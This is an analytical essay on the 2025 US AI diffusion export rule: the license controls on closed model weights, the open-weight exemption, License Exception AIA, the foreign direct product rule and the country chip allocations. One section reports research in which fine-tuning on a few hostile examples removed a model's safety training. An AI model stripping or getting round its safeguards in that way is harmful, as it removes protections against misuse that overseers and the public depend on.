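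BIS cited the NTIA report by name twice in the diffusion rule, once after stating that open weights would need no license, and once to support a promise that the government would keep monitoring open models and consider what to do if the risks grew. These citations are evidence that the report influenced the rule, but BIS did not say that the report had decided the matter. BIS also did not adopt the most useful part of NTIA's plan, because it set no threshold at which the exemption would end or come up for review.

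NTIA had mentioned existing export law as one possible way to restrict access to weights, though it did not examine whether the law would allow this. BIS therefore chose not to use an option that NTIA, another Commerce Department agency, had left open.

### Free speech and the problem of recall

A license requirement for publishing weights would probably have been challenged in court. NTIA reported that some commenters on its inquiry argued that the First Amendment protects the sharing of weights, by analogy with protections some courts have recognized for open-source software. *Public Interest Comment* (2024), from the Abundance Institute, an advocacy group, argued that the amendment limits the government's power over both the publication and the use of open models.

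NTIA did not settle the legal question, and courts would still have to decide which restrictions on weights affect expressive speech. It did suggest that a restriction would face fewer legal challenges if it responded to something a model does, such as a demonstrated ability to evade human control, rather than to expression. A compute threshold looks fairly safe by this test because it depends on the number of operations, not on any message. But a rule using such a threshold would be easier to challenge if it restricted publication, since researchers publish weights partly to let others check and build on their work.

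BIS did not mention free speech when it explained the exemption. Its lawyers may well have considered the issue, and the NTIA report that BIS cited discusses it, but there is no documentary evidence that it shaped the rule.

The difficulty of recalling published weights is often given as another reason for the exemption, but it only justifies exempting models that are already public. NTIA wrote that once a capability appears in an open model, removing it from circulation may be impossible, and a license requirement for weights already on thousands of computers would achieve nothing. For unreleased models, the same difficulty is a reason to act early, and NTIA said that restrictions work best before release. BIS used this argument to justify controlling closed weights, since further copying would be hard to stop after a single diversion.

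### The largest leak

One objection to the exemption is that it applied no matter how capable the model was. BIS justified the presumption of denial for closed weights by warning that a terrorist organization with a copy could permanently gain the full range of the model's abilities, and that anyone who holds the weights can more easily remove the safeguards. Both warnings apply equally to open-weight models.

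Removing a model's safeguards takes little effort. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, defends open models but concedes this point. He cites a 2024 experiment by Qi and colleagues, who undid a model's safety training by fine-tuning it on ten hostile examples for less than 20 cents. The UK's AI Security Institute found in 2025 that a few dozen examples and a few minutes were enough, despite techniques designed to prevent tampering.

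Gomes replies that closed models have the same weakness. Qi and colleagues succeeded with Meta's open Llama 2 and also with OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune over the internet. Gomes is correct, but OpenAI can inspect the examples that customers submit, close their accounts or withdraw the service. Meta cannot do any of this to someone who has downloaded Llama 2.

In early 2025, commercial interest did more than any regulation to keep developers from publishing the strongest US models. BIS reasonably judged that developers were keeping their most advanced weights private, but companies can change their plans, and the diffusion rule gave them a small incentive to publish. A developer that wanted customers in middle countries to run its model on their own servers could apply for a license and expect a refusal, or it could publish the weights and need no license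 anywhere.

BIS probably could not have closed the gap on its own. NTIA observed that the risks would continue regardless of US policy unless other capable countries also restricted open weights. Gomes argues that restrictions can make matters worse by moving users from services that someone can audit to ones that nobody monitors, but much of his evidence comes from other settings. He cites the smuggling of at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and a Gartner survey in which 69 percent of organizations knew or suspected that employees were using forbidden public AI tools. These examples show that people get around restrictions, but they do not measure what happens when a government restricts open weights. A restriction that some people evade may still reduce the total number of dangerous users.

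### Closed US firms and Chinese open models

The opposite complaint is that BIS burdened the wrong companies. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, the same month BIS issued the diffusion rule. R1 was open-weight, and according to Gomes it "claimed to rival" the leading closed systems at a fraction of the cost. The strongest US models were closed, so 4E091 would have applied to them once they crossed the threshold, while anyone could download R1 and its successors for free.

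The rule would have burdened sales of the weights themselves, because BIS did not restrict online access to models. A bank that must keep its data in the country, or a ministry that fears losing access, may want the weights on its own machines. Exporting a closed US model's weights to a Brazilian ministry would have required a license, which BIS would have reviewed under a presumption of denial, while the ministry could simply have downloaded a Chinese open model.

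I don't think closed developers would lose much business directly from this control, because they rarely give customers their weights anyway. They lose buyers who want the weights mostly because they choose to sell access instead. The objection is stronger against a control that also covered open models, which would have driven US developers out of the one part of the market where buyers insist on having the weights.

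That market has grown a lot. According to a law firm's July 2026 post on Mondaq, Chinese models handle roughly 61 percent of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Alibaba's Qwen family has had more than a billion downloads and is the basis for about 40 percent of new derivative models on Hugging Face. Governments are using these models too. The United Arab Emirates built its K2 Think model on Qwen, and Singapore moved its SEA-LION model to a Qwen base.

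These figures overstate how far Chinese models have displaced US ones. OpenRouter attracts developers who like to compare models and prices, while many customers of closed US developers buy directly. Downloads are also a poor measure of use, since one company may download a model a hundred times while another downloads it once and serves millions of people. 4E091 cannot have caused the shift, because BIS never enforced it.

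For countries without much hardware, an open model may be the only way to have an advanced model of their own. Gomes cites a 2024 count by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, who found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offer the graphics processors used for AI. The others cannot realistically train a frontier model, but they can adapt a smaller open one. According to Mondaq, more than a third of the national AI projects built on open models use US ones. The best argument for the exemption is probably that it allowed US developers to keep competing for these projects.

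### How far open models trail in 2026

Both complaints depend on how far open models lag behind closed ones. When open models are years behind, controlling closed weights protects something valuable, and exempting open models gives away little. Once open models catch up, the control protects nothing, because the exemption lets adversaries download the capabilities it was meant to keep from them.

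US government testers have found leading open-weight models to be less than a year behind the frontier. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which succeeded the AI Safety Institute, found in May 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind, as Mondaq reports. In July it judged GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, comparable overall to Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released about six months earlier. CAISI called GLM-5.2 "probably the most capable open-weight AI model" at the time of its release.

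Some results suggest an even smaller gap. On 16 July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and promised to publish its full weights by 27 July. It was the first Chinese model to top a major coding leaderboard, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. But a single coding leaderboard is much weaker evidence than a broad evaluation, because a developer can concentrate on coding and lag elsewhere. CAISI's two estimates do not establish a trend, because they concern different models and describe the lag in different ways.

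A lag of six to eight months gives the control some value, though less than its security-minded critics would like. BIS wanted advanced abilities to spread in stages, so that officials could understand the risks of each generation and developers could prepare safeguards before the weights were widely available. It had not promised to keep those abilities from the rest of the world permanently. Half a year is enough time to test a model and fix some of the software flaws it can exploit, but not to rebuild a country's defenses against biological weapons.

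CAISI's comparison also shows that the floor would have been awkward to apply. If GLM-5.2 matches Opus 4.6, BIS's stated reasoning implies that there was little to gain from controlling the weights of Opus 4.6. But under the control list, their status would depend on whether Anthropic had used fewer operations than the best public methods need to produce a model as good as GLM-5.2. Anthropic knows how many operations it used, but federal officials would have had to estimate how many the public methods need, and update that estimate whenever someone published a better model.

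## When a license was needed to send weights abroad

A developer with a closed model above the threshold needed a license to send its weights to any other country, even Canada or Japan. BIS applied the requirement to exports, reexports and in-country transfers, and classed it as a regional stability control. The agency added a separate antiterrorism control for Iran, Syria and North Korea.

An exporter first had to establish where the recipient, and any company that owned it, had its headquarters. If these were in listed countries, the exporter could usually rely on a license exception without applying. Otherwise it had to apply for a license and could expect a refusal.

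### How BIS would have reviewed an application

BIS gave three conflicting accounts of its review policy. In the preamble, it first announced a presumption of denial for "every license application" involving controlled weights. A page later, it limited that presumption to destinations outside the listed countries and announced a presumption of approval for those countries. In the regulation itself, BIS based the presumption on the end user instead of the destination. It presumed denial if the end user or its ultimate parent (the company at the top of its chain of owners) was headquartered outside the listed countries, and it stated no presumption for other end users.

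The difference affects companies that operate away from home.

| Recipient of the weights | Regulation, by headquarters | Preamble's second account, by destination |
|---|---|---|
| Emirati company in Abu Dhabi | Denial | Denial |
| Emirati company's branch in London | Denial | Approval |
| US company's own office in Shanghai | None stated | Denial |
| Japanese company in Osaka with inadequate security | None stated | Approval |

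The text of a regulation normally prevails over the agency's explanation of it, so the Emirati branch in London should have expected a refusal. The Shanghai result looks like a drafting mistake, because BIS wanted above all to keep weights out of China, yet its regulation contains no presumption against a US company taking them there. Officials could still have refused such an application on its merits.

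BIS defended the presumption of denial as a way to give every application the same level of scrutiny. Officials would check whether the end user might divert the weights and whether it had adequate security. They could have made the same checks under case-by-case review, so the main effect of the presumption would have been that applicants lost doubtful cases.

### License Exception AIA

BIS allowed only one license exception for weights, called Artificial Intelligence Authorization, or AIA. An exporter could use it if the recipient met three conditions:

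- the recipient or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in a listed country;
- the recipient was located outside Country Group D:5 and Macau;
- it would store the weights in a facility that met BIS's security conditions, whether or not BIS had approved the facility as a validated end user.

The exception existed because BIS thought US developers might need copies of their models abroad to serve foreign customers well. A distant server adds delay, and one data center can handle only a limited number of requests.

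Suppose a US laboratory wants to serve Asian customers from its own data center near Osaka. Copying the weights there is an export, and Japan is not exempt from the license requirement. But because the recipient is the laboratory itself or a subsidiary with an American parent, the laboratory can use License Exception AIA instead of applying for a license if the data center meets the security conditions.

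Not all lawyers read the exception this way. In a law firm's summary on Mondaq, the storage condition applies only when the recipient is outside the listed countries, which would exempt the Osaka data center. Thompson Hine, another law firm, does not mention the condition in its summary. But in the regulation, BIS limited its general permission for recipients in listed countries to chips and related software and technology. It authorized exports of weights in a separate paragraph, which contains the storage condition and makes no allowance for Japan. BIS also wrote in the preamble that exporters could use the exception for weights only if they ensured that the end user had the required security. A laboratory that relied on the looser reading could have exported its weights without the license it needed.

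The headquarters test is also unclear when a company and its ultimate parent are based in different countries. Read literally, the paragraph on weights covers a company that has either its own headquarters or its ultimate parent in a listed country, so a firm headquartered in London with a parent in Abu Dhabi would pass. But in the preamble, BIS ruled out any recipient whose ultimate parent was based outside the listed countries. The regulation's presumption of denial would also apply to such a firm, so a cautious exporter would have treated the London firm as Emirati.

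Exporting weights under License Exception AIA required little paperwork. The exporter had to keep records of its use of the exception, but it did not need the signed buyer certification that BIS required before a chip shipment. Once the laboratory had set up in Osaka, it could put further copies in its own data centers in Ireland or Brazil on the same terms.

### Giving the weights to an Emirati company

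Suppose the same laboratory wants to give its weights to a company headquartered in Abu Dhabi. The United Arab Emirates was a middle country, so the company fails the headquarters test and the laboratory has to apply for a license, with a presumption that the application will be denied. The laboratory would need a license even if the company kept the weights in the same building near Osaka.

Yet the laboratory could use AIA to put the same weights in its own data center in Abu Dhabi. Thieves in the city, or the local government, could get at that data center as easily as one owned by an Emirati firm. BIS was relying on the US laboratory to guard the weights, since American courts can reach its executives and it has commercial reasons to protect them. Distinguishing between owners is reasonable when the danger is that the recipient will pass the weights on, but it does little to prevent a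 break-in. For that, BIS relied on the security conditions.

The laboratory could still sell the Emirati company online access to the model, including through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model. In its guidelines for approved data centers, BIS stated that API access and rented computing power for inference (running a trained model) "are not prohibited". BIS said it would prohibit these services only if the United States imposed equivalent restrictions on computing resources at home.

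The Emirati company could therefore build a product on the US model through the API, or rent US chips to run an open model. It could not hold the controlled weights without a license, even with permission to rent chips for inference, because giving it the weights to run on those chips would have been a separate transfer.

An API does not suit customers who must keep their data on their own machines, as some hospitals do. But NTIA noted in its work on open models that running a model locally also makes misuse harder to monitor. BIS gave up the privacy that local use offers hospitals in order to deny the same privacy to weapons programs.

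### Employees with access to the weights

AI companies hire from all over the world, so applying the deemed-export rule to model weights could have required them to apply for a license for almost every foreign researcher with access to the weights.

BIS exempted deemed exports and deemed reexports from the license requirement when they went to "permanent regular employees" of companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in a listed country. The United States is on the list, so American laboratories qualified. The exemption had no nationality test, so an Indian or Chinese citizen on the permanent staff could work with the weights without a license. The security conditions for storage included staff vetting, which reduced some of the risk.

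In the preamble, BIS described the exemption as covering anyone such a company employed. The regulation itself was narrower, so a visiting academic or short-term contractor might not have qualified. The exemption covered only access within a country. If an employee had flown to Beijing with the weights on a drive, the company would have made an ordinary export to China.

### Models trained abroad on US chips

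A license requirement for American weights would have left an obvious way out, since a developer could train the model overseas and claim that it had never been American. BIS closed this route with a foreign direct product rule for weights, in section 734.9(l) of the EAR. It relied on an older rule of the same kind for chips, so US jurisdiction passes through several stages:

1. A factory outside the United States makes advanced chips with equipment derived from certain US technology or software.
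2. Under the older rule, those chips are subject to the EAR, even if no American company touched them.
3. A data center outside the United States uses the chips to train a closed model above the threshold.
4. Under the new rule, the model's weights are also subject to the EAR, wherever they go next.

BIS treated the chips or servers as a "major component" of a plant and the weights as the plant's product. The developer's nationality made no difference. *BIS Announces Worldwide Export Controls On Advanced Chips And AI Models* (2025), an alert from the law firm Simpson Thacher, notes that the control reached models trained entirely outside the United States, by non-US personnel, in foreign cloud computing centers.

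BIS specified that the rule still covered a model's weights after someone fine-tuned or quantized them. Quantization stores each weight less precisely to make the file smaller. At half a byte a weight, the two-terabyte file described earlier would shrink to 500 gigabytes but would still be controlled. BIS added that fine-tuning a controlled foreign model on uncontrolled hardware would not remove it from US jurisdiction.

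According to a summary on Mondaq, the rule covered a model that a company trained on uncontrolled hardware and then fine-tuned on US-controlled chips, because the last stage of production used the listed equipment. That reading fits BIS's broad wording, but under it even a small amount of work on controlled chips would bring a model under the rule. To be safe, a foreign developer would have had to keep such chips out of the whole process.

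A Chinese-designed chip could be subject to the EAR if it was powerful enough and its factory relied on the specified US technology, so buying from a non-American brand did not necessarily avoid the rule. Chips below the performance limits in the relevant control list entries were outside the rule, but a developer would have needed many more of them to reach 10^26 operations.

BIS stressed that jurisdiction over a model did not necessarily mean that anyone needed a license. The owner still had to make a controlled transfer and fail to qualify for AIA. (In section 734.9(l), BIS referred readers to the review policy for chips instead of the one for weights. This was presumably a slip, since the preamble applies the ordinary 4E091 policy to foreign-made weights.)

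### A French model and a Chinese one

A French developer could train a model in France on US-controlled chips without a license. The finished weights would be subject to the EAR, but the developer would not yet have exported or transferred them. Giving them to a French bank would be an in-country transfer, and the developer could use License Exception AIA if the bank met the security conditions. It could also use the exception to put a copy in its own data center in Singapore.

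If a Brazilian ministry wanted the weights, however, the French developer would need a US license to send its French-made product to Brazil, and BIS would presume denial. Approval from the French government would make no difference under US law.

If a Chinese company trains a covered model in Beijing on US-controlled chips, it does not appear to need a license to copy the weights to its own data center in Shenzhen and keep using them for the same purpose. The weights stay in China, and the copying is not an in-country transfer because neither the end user nor the end use changes.

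The company would need a license to give the model to a different Chinese company, the example Simpson Thacher uses. AIA would not be available, and BIS would presume denial. The company would also need a license to change the end use, for instance by using a commercial model for weapons design, even if no one else were involved.

The Chinese company would have been very unlikely to apply for a license. BIS cannot search servers in Shenzhen without China's cooperation, and after years of chip controls, the company might have acquired its hardware illegally. The requirement would have been more effective outside China. If the company had trained its model on rented chips in Malaysia, moving the weights to China would have been a reexport, and the Malaysian data center would have had a reason to comply because a violation could have endangered its future chip supply.

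### What cloud providers had to ask

The Malaysian data center was a difficult case because renting out computing power was not itself an export. BIS dealt with this by adding "red flag 28" to its guidance on how companies should know their customers. A red flag is a warning sign that should make a company ask questions before it goes ahead.

The flag applied when a provider helped train a covered model for a customer whose headquarters or ultimate parent was outside the listed countries. BIS wrote that the provider should ask whether the customer intended to export the model. If so, the provider should apply for any necessary license or tell the customer to do so. A provider that went ahead regardless might have "aided and abetted" a violation.

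In the preamble, BIS used a domestic example to explain the problem. An American cloud provider trains a model for the US subsidiary of a foreign corporation, then gives the subsidiary the weights. The weights have not left the country, so there is no export under an ordinary license check, but the subsidiary might then send them to its parent. BIS worded the flag more broadly than this example, without requiring the provider to be American or the customer to be a US subsidiary.

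A provider knows how much computing its customers rent, but not necessarily what they use it for. A thousand chips that each performed 10^15 operations a second would complete about 2.6 × 10^24 operations in a month, less than 3 percent of the 10^26 threshold. Most customers could not have come close to the threshold, so a provider could have ignored them without looking at their work. A large customer could have evaded this check by splitting its training between providers, or by starting from weights whose training had already used most of the 10^26 operations.

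The guidance was mild for such a serious risk. BIS did not tell providers to refuse the work or verify the customer's answer, and a customer could lie. The flag would mainly have affected providers who preferred not to ask, because once BIS had published the warning, they could no longer plausibly claim they had not considered the possibility.

### Objections to the extraterritorial reach

Simpson Thacher reports that US chipmakers and industry associations urged the incoming administration to withdraw the diffusion rule because they considered it too broad and burdensome. The control on foreign-made weights is especially open to that criticism. A French laboratory could train a model in France with French researchers and its own data, and its only link to the United States might be that a factory in Taiwan used American technology to make the chips. Other governments could make similar claims.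 Advanced chips also depend on Dutch lithography machines, but few Americans would accept that the Netherlands should therefore license exports of American models.

BIS replied that the danger was the same wherever a model was trained. A terrorist could do as much harm with the weights of a French model as with those of an equally capable American one. BIS also said it had found many foreign developers using, or planning to use, chips made directly with US technology. Without the foreign direct product rule, US companies would have faced restrictions that foreign competitors using the same chips did not.

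This is a good argument for a common standard among countries that make advanced models, but a weaker one for having the United States set it. BIS did not explain why an ally with its own export controls could not license its own laboratories. AIA reduced the practical burden on allies but left US jurisdiction in place. The French developer would have noticed that jurisdiction mostly when it sold weights to a customer in a middle country.

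Developers *in* the middle countries had more reason to complain. If an Indian company trained a covered model in Mumbai on US-controlled chips, it would have needed a license to give the weights to an Indian hospital chain, and BIS would have reviewed the application with a presumption of denial. A government could reasonably object to another country's veto over a transfer between two of its own companies.

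BIS did not expect many such cases, because it designed its chip limits to let middle countries develop "any AI models short of the frontier". But the threshold was fixed at 10^26 operations, while the frontier keeps advancing. Within a few years, a middle-country developer could have crossed the threshold with a model well behind the best American ones. The exemption tied to the most capable open model might then have removed the license requirement, if officials had kept that comparison up to date.

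The foreign direct product rule also gave foreign developers a reason to avoid US-controlled chips. Few could have done so in 2025 without accepting slower hardware, so any effect would have come later, as alternatives improved.

### Licensing a file that anyone can copy

Officials cannot inspect weights at the border as they can chips, and someone stealing weights would not apply for a license. One might conclude that a license requirement for weights would burden only honest companies.

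BIS accepted that officials cannot recover a file once it has spread, but drew the opposite conclusion, that they have to concentrate on the first transfer, when a known company still decides who receives the file. NTIA's discussion of peer-to-peer file sharing supports this. People designed that technology so that no single party could control it, and a license would come too late for a file already circulating there.

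BIS's case is also stronger because the few companies able to train such models have lawyers, investors and a business that depends on obeying the law. BIS estimated that the whole diffusion rule, including its chip controls, would add only about 800 submissions. An agency can supervise a small group of well-known exporters even if it cannot monitor the internet. The EAR had also covered software and technical information, which are just as easy to copy, long before it covered AI weights.

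A license requirement can also reduce theft indirectly, by limiting the number of copies that could be stolen and requiring recipients to store them securely. But most of this benefit comes from the security conditions, which the license requirement applied only to copies sent abroad. A US laboratory could keep its weights on a badly protected server in California without a license, even though a foreign intelligence service could steal them from there.

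BIS also neglected to ask for information that would have helped it enforce the control. Companies that used AIA for weights had to keep records, but they did not have to tell BIS that they had transferred them or where the copies were. Chip exporters, by contrast, had to send BIS the buyer's certification once the buyer's total was large enough. A short notice for each new storage site would have taken a laboratory very little effort and given investigators a list of places to start after a leak.

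## Country tiers and limits on chips

BIS controlled chips along with weights because anyone with enough chips can train a model or run a stolen one. It reasoned that limiting large chip sales abroad would limit who could make the most advanced models.

BIS's earlier chip controls had targeted countries where it believed an army or intelligence service could make military use of even a few advanced chips. Elsewhere, BIS worried about quantities large enough to train a frontier model. It also wanted to know where chips were going, and cited press reports that Chinese companies had bought restricted chips through subsidiaries in countries the controls did not cover.

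Limits on chips do more to prevent training than to prevent the use of stolen weights. Nvidia's H100, a common data center chip when BIS wrote the rule, has 80 gigabytes of memory. Twenty-five H100s could hold the two-terabyte file described earlier, and a few more would provide working space. BIS let most buyers outside the embargoed countries each import about 1,700 H100s a year without a license. A national limit would restrict how many people could use a stolen model at once, but a single weapons laboratory would not need many chips.

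### How BIS grouped countries

Twelve of the 18 allied destinations on BIS's list were in Europe: the United Kingdom, Norway, Sweden, Denmark, Finland, Germany, France, Belgium, the Netherlands, Ireland, Spain and Italy. The other six were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. BIS said it looked for governments that had taken measures to stop advanced technology from leaking, and for economies whose firms would use AI in ways that served common security and foreign policy interests. It did not publish an assessment of each country against these criteria.

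| Group | Destinations | Treatment of advanced data center chips |
|---|---|---|
| Listed countries (often called Tier 1) | The United States and the 18 allies | License exception AIA for companies based there, with no limit on quantity |
| Middle countries (Tier 2) | All others, including Poland, Switzerland, India, Israel, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates | No license for small orders; presumption of approval for larger ones until the country's allocation ran out, then denial |
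| Country Group D:5 and Macau (Tier 3) | Embargoed countries, including China, Russia and Iran | Presumption of denial for any quantity |

Sales to the 18 allies carried minor conditions, although the White House said in a fact sheet, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that "no restrictions" applied to them. A Japanese buyer, for example, had to certify that it would not pass the chips to companies based outside the listed countries or rent them to such companies for training controlled models. Once a buyer's total reached 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s, the seller had to send BIS the certification.

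As with weights, BIS considered where a buyer had its headquarters. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia faced the same presumption of denial as its parent in Beijing. This treatment of companies headquartered in China and other embargoed countries dates from November 2023, and BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that it still applies, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

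The diffusion rule made buying chips easier for some middle-tier countries. Chip exports to the United Arab Emirates had needed licenses since 2023, but the rule let universities there place small orders without one. Exports to Poland had not needed licenses, so the allocation was a new restriction on Polish buyers.

### The limits in H100 chips

BIS set its limits in total processing performance (TPP) so that buyers could not get around them by choosing fewer but faster chips. A chip's TPP is its top speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800 (989 × 16).

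| Limit | TPP | H100 equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Allocation for each middle country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | About 50,000 |
| Allocation with government assurances | Up to 1.58 billion | About 100,000 |
| Low-volume exception, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | About 1,700 |

The White House gave the same numbers but called the chips only "advanced GPUs" (graphics processing units, the type of chip that does most AI work). The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) identifies the chip behind the 50,000 figure as the A100, but the A100 is an older Nvidia chip with a TPP of about 5,000, so the allocation would have covered roughly 158,000 of them.

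The worldwide license requirement applied to chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and to chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more if they had high enough performance for their area. Without the second threshold, a buyer could have assembled a powerful cluster from many small, dense chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the trade group for US chipmakers, complained in its comments to BIS (2025) that the controls reached consumer products such as gaming hardware. But another license exception, ACA, let sellers ship chips not designed or marketed for data centers to any buyer outside the embargoed group.

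The national allocation was a single total for 2025 through 2027, which BIS called a "cumulative installed base". A country that used up its 790 million TPP in 2025 would therefore get nothing more in 2026. Chips from before 2025 did not count toward it. A government could have its allocation raised by up to 100 percent by giving the United States assurances that, according to the White House, would align its policies on export controls, clean energy and technology security with those of the US. BIS set no figures for the years after 2027 because it expected security needs and the industry to change.

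### Poland's chips, order by order

Suppose Polish buyers order only H100s (15,800 TPP each), and none has the validated status that would give it a separate allocation.

| Order | Chips | Counted against Poland | Left for Poland |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025: ten universities and hospitals buy 1,000 each | 10,000 | None | 790 million TPP |
| 2025: a Polish cloud company | 20,000 | 316 million TPP | 474 million TPP |
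| 2026: a US cloud company's data center in Warsaw | 25,000 | 395 million TPP | 79 million TPP |
| 2027: a Polish bank | 6,000 | 79 million TPP | None |

The universities and hospitals use License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP), so they need no license and their chips do not count against Poland's allocation. The two cloud companies have to apply for licenses, with a presumption of approval.

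The bank wants 6,000 chips when Poland has only 5,000 left under its limit. It can apply for a license for 5,000 and buy the other 1,000 under LPP. If a telephone company then orders 3,000, it can buy about 1,700 under LPP, but BIS will refuse the rest. By then Poland has imported 61,000 chips. BIS would approve more large orders only if the Polish government gave assurances or the buyers qualified as validated end users.

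The regulation was unclear about whether the US cloud company could get more chips for its Warsaw data center in 2027. In one paragraph, BIS promised a presumption of approval for any company headquartered in a listed country and set no limit on quantity. In the next, it announced a policy of denial for any middle country that had used up its allocation. The data center would fit both descriptions if Poland had none left. BIS said in its published answers that chips shipped under a license would count against the host country's allocation, but it did not say which policy would apply once that allocation was gone.

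The association also pointed out that if some of the Polish cloud company's chips failed and it needed a license for replacements, the new chips would use up more of the allocation even though Poland had gained no computing power. A separate exception for repairs covered only some of these cases.

Small orders under LPP could also add up, since thirty unrelated buyers could together import as much in one year as Poland's allocation allowed in three. BIS counted purchases at the level of the ultimate parent, so a company could not multiply its limit by creating subsidiaries. Sellers also had to send BIS each buyer's certification and report shipments of about 200 H100s in advance. But buyers under LPP, unlike those under AIA, did not have to certify that they would not rent their chips to a common customer.

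### What a middle country could train

We can check whether the allocations would have kept middle-tier countries behind the frontier, as BIS intended, by comparing them with the threshold of 10^26 operations. We assume that chips run at 40 percent of their top speed during training.

Fifty thousand H100s would then do about 2 × 10^19 operations a second and reach 10^26 operations in 58 days. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that training Claude Opus 4 took 1.5 × 10^26 operations, which the same chips could do in about three months. A middle country that put its entire allocation into one cluster could therefore have trained a model that BIS would have controlled.

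In practice, Poland's chips would have been spread among several owners who bought them to serve customers. The Diplomat compares the allocation with a data center that Elon Musk's xAI had recently completed, which had 100,000 chips of the same kind, twice what a middle-tier country could license in three years. BIS expected that by the end of the decade developers would build clusters many times larger than any that then existed.

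The allocation would have kept a middle-tier country behind the leading US companies, but would still have let it train models with more than 10^26 operations. This makes more sense if BIS mainly cared about who was ahead than if models above that threshold are dangerous in anyone's hands, which was BIS's reason for controlling their weights.

The low-volume exception was much safer. A single buyer with 1,700 H100s would need almost five years to reach 10^26 operations. If it bought another 1,700 at the start of each year, it would still need more than two and a half years.

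### What supporters expected

Many analysts saw the tiers as a way to decide where the next large data centers would go. In a January 2025 paper excerpted in Longterm Wiki's *RAND Perspectives on AI Safety and Governance*, Lennart Heim, a researcher at the policy institute RAND, described computing power as a "strategic leverage point" that the United States could use to shape how AI spread. US and allied companies dominated the supply of the chips that any country needed to build large AI data centers.

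In a January analysis, the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a foreign policy research institute, treated the rule as a compromise. US officials wanted American companies to benefit from investment in places such as Southeast Asia, where governments were paying for data centers full of Nvidia chips. They also wanted the United States and its closest allies to keep physical control of the most capable systems, in case AI proved decisive for economic and military power. A government with physical control of a facility can inspect it, enforce its laws there or cut off access. It has much less influence over a cluster in a country that later changes sides.

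In *Silent Saboteurs* (2025), analysts at the research firm Rhodium Group inferred that BIS had a more ambitious commercial aim, which was to make other countries dependent on US infrastructure and standards before China could produce enough chips to offer an alternative. A company in a middle-tier country that wanted more than the default allocation would have to accept US security conditions, and once it had built its data centers around American hardware, switching would be expensive.

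The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Closing Window to Win* also argues that the rule gave companies in middle countries a reason to work with American suppliers and separate themselves from Chinese ones. The foundation warns that the US advantage will not last because China has launched a massive effort to make its own chips. Its argument and Rhodium's both depend on timing, since the United States would have little to offer in exchange for the conditions if it waited until Chinese chips were plentiful.

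The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, gave the rule qualified support in April 2025 comments. It endorsed the aim of keeping advanced AI from China and other adversaries, and warned that even a short pause in the controls could let buyers stockpile and smuggle chips. But it wanted BIS to write only rules it had the capacity to enforce.

Standard allocations spared BIS from negotiating with each country separately. In May 2025, as the Trump administration prepared to drop the tiers, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that country-by-country deals would require dozens of negotiations and thousands of licensing decisions, and that the government did not have enough staff to handle them. It also warned that officials might give away valuable technology for illusory trade concessions, or that a backlog of applications might unintentionally halt exports.

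These arguments are plausible, but the evidence for them mostly shows that the United States had leverage in early 2025. It does not show that middle countries would respond to the limits as BIS hoped. Those countries could accept the conditions, build less, or look for other suppliers.

### Objections to a uniform allocation

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) received 67 comments on the rule in docket BIS-2025-0001. The Semiconductor Industry Association filed its comments on 15 April 2025, a month early, because compliance was due the day the comment period ended. Its members account for more than 99 percent of US chip industry revenue, so they must include Nvidia.

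The association's most convincing objection is that BIS set the same limit for every middle-tier country. India and Luxembourg would each have been allowed 50,000 H100s, which is about one for every 29,000 people in India and one for every 13 in Luxembourg. In *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis points out that the group also varied politically, from Singapore, which can buy American F-35 jets, to Yemen, from which militants had attacked American ships.

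A uniform allocation makes some sense if the goal is to prevent any one country from building a frontier cluster, because a cluster of 100,000 chips can train the same model in India as in Luxembourg. But most chips in a large country serve ordinary customers, and India has far more of them than Luxembourg. Limiting the size of each cluster would have addressed the risk of a frontier cluster more directly than limiting each country's total.

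The association predicted that rationing would also lead companies to apply early and ask for more chips than they needed, partly to keep chips from competitors. One large cloud company could use up a country's entire allocation. The prediction was reasonable. In the Polish example, two cloud companies took 90 percent of the allocation before the bank placed its order.

The association's complaint about double counting is weaker. It warned that BIS would count the same processing power repeatedly as unfinished chips moved between factories in different countries, so places with large packaging plants would exceed their allocations without gaining any usable computers. But under the regulation, BIS would count only licensed chips, and another new exception let private manufacturers receive chips for production without a license. The problem would have remained for work the exception did not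 cover, such as repairs.

The association said BIS had written the rule without formal industry consultation, while the White House said the rule followed ten months of engagement with industry representatives, allies and members of Congress. Both accounts can be true, since officials can talk to companies for months without showing them a draft or asking for formal comments.

### Allies in the middle group

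Ten members of the European Union were listed countries, and the other 17, including Poland, Portugal, Czechia, Greece and the Baltic states, were middle countries. Goods normally move freely within the EU's single market, but under the diffusion rule, a German company's shipment of advanced chips to Poland would have been a reexport under US law. Unless an exception applied, the company would have needed a US license, and the chips would have counted against Poland's allocation.

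A company's home country also determined how the rule treated its operations abroad. For example, a Polish company could not use License Exception AIA for a data center in Frankfurt, but a German company could.

The rule also split NATO members between tiers. The association said more than twenty were in the middle group, but the number on BIS's list is 19. It called the treatment of these allies inexplicable and asked BIS to use its existing country groups, which already identified low-risk partners and were familiar to exporters from other controls.

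BIS could have answered that it was looking for countries that could prevent chips from being diverted, and that a loyal ally can still have weak customs enforcement. But it never said which of the 19 had failed on that point, so their governments could not tell what they needed to fix. Offering assurances would only raise their allocation, and BIS set out no procedure for joining the listed countries.

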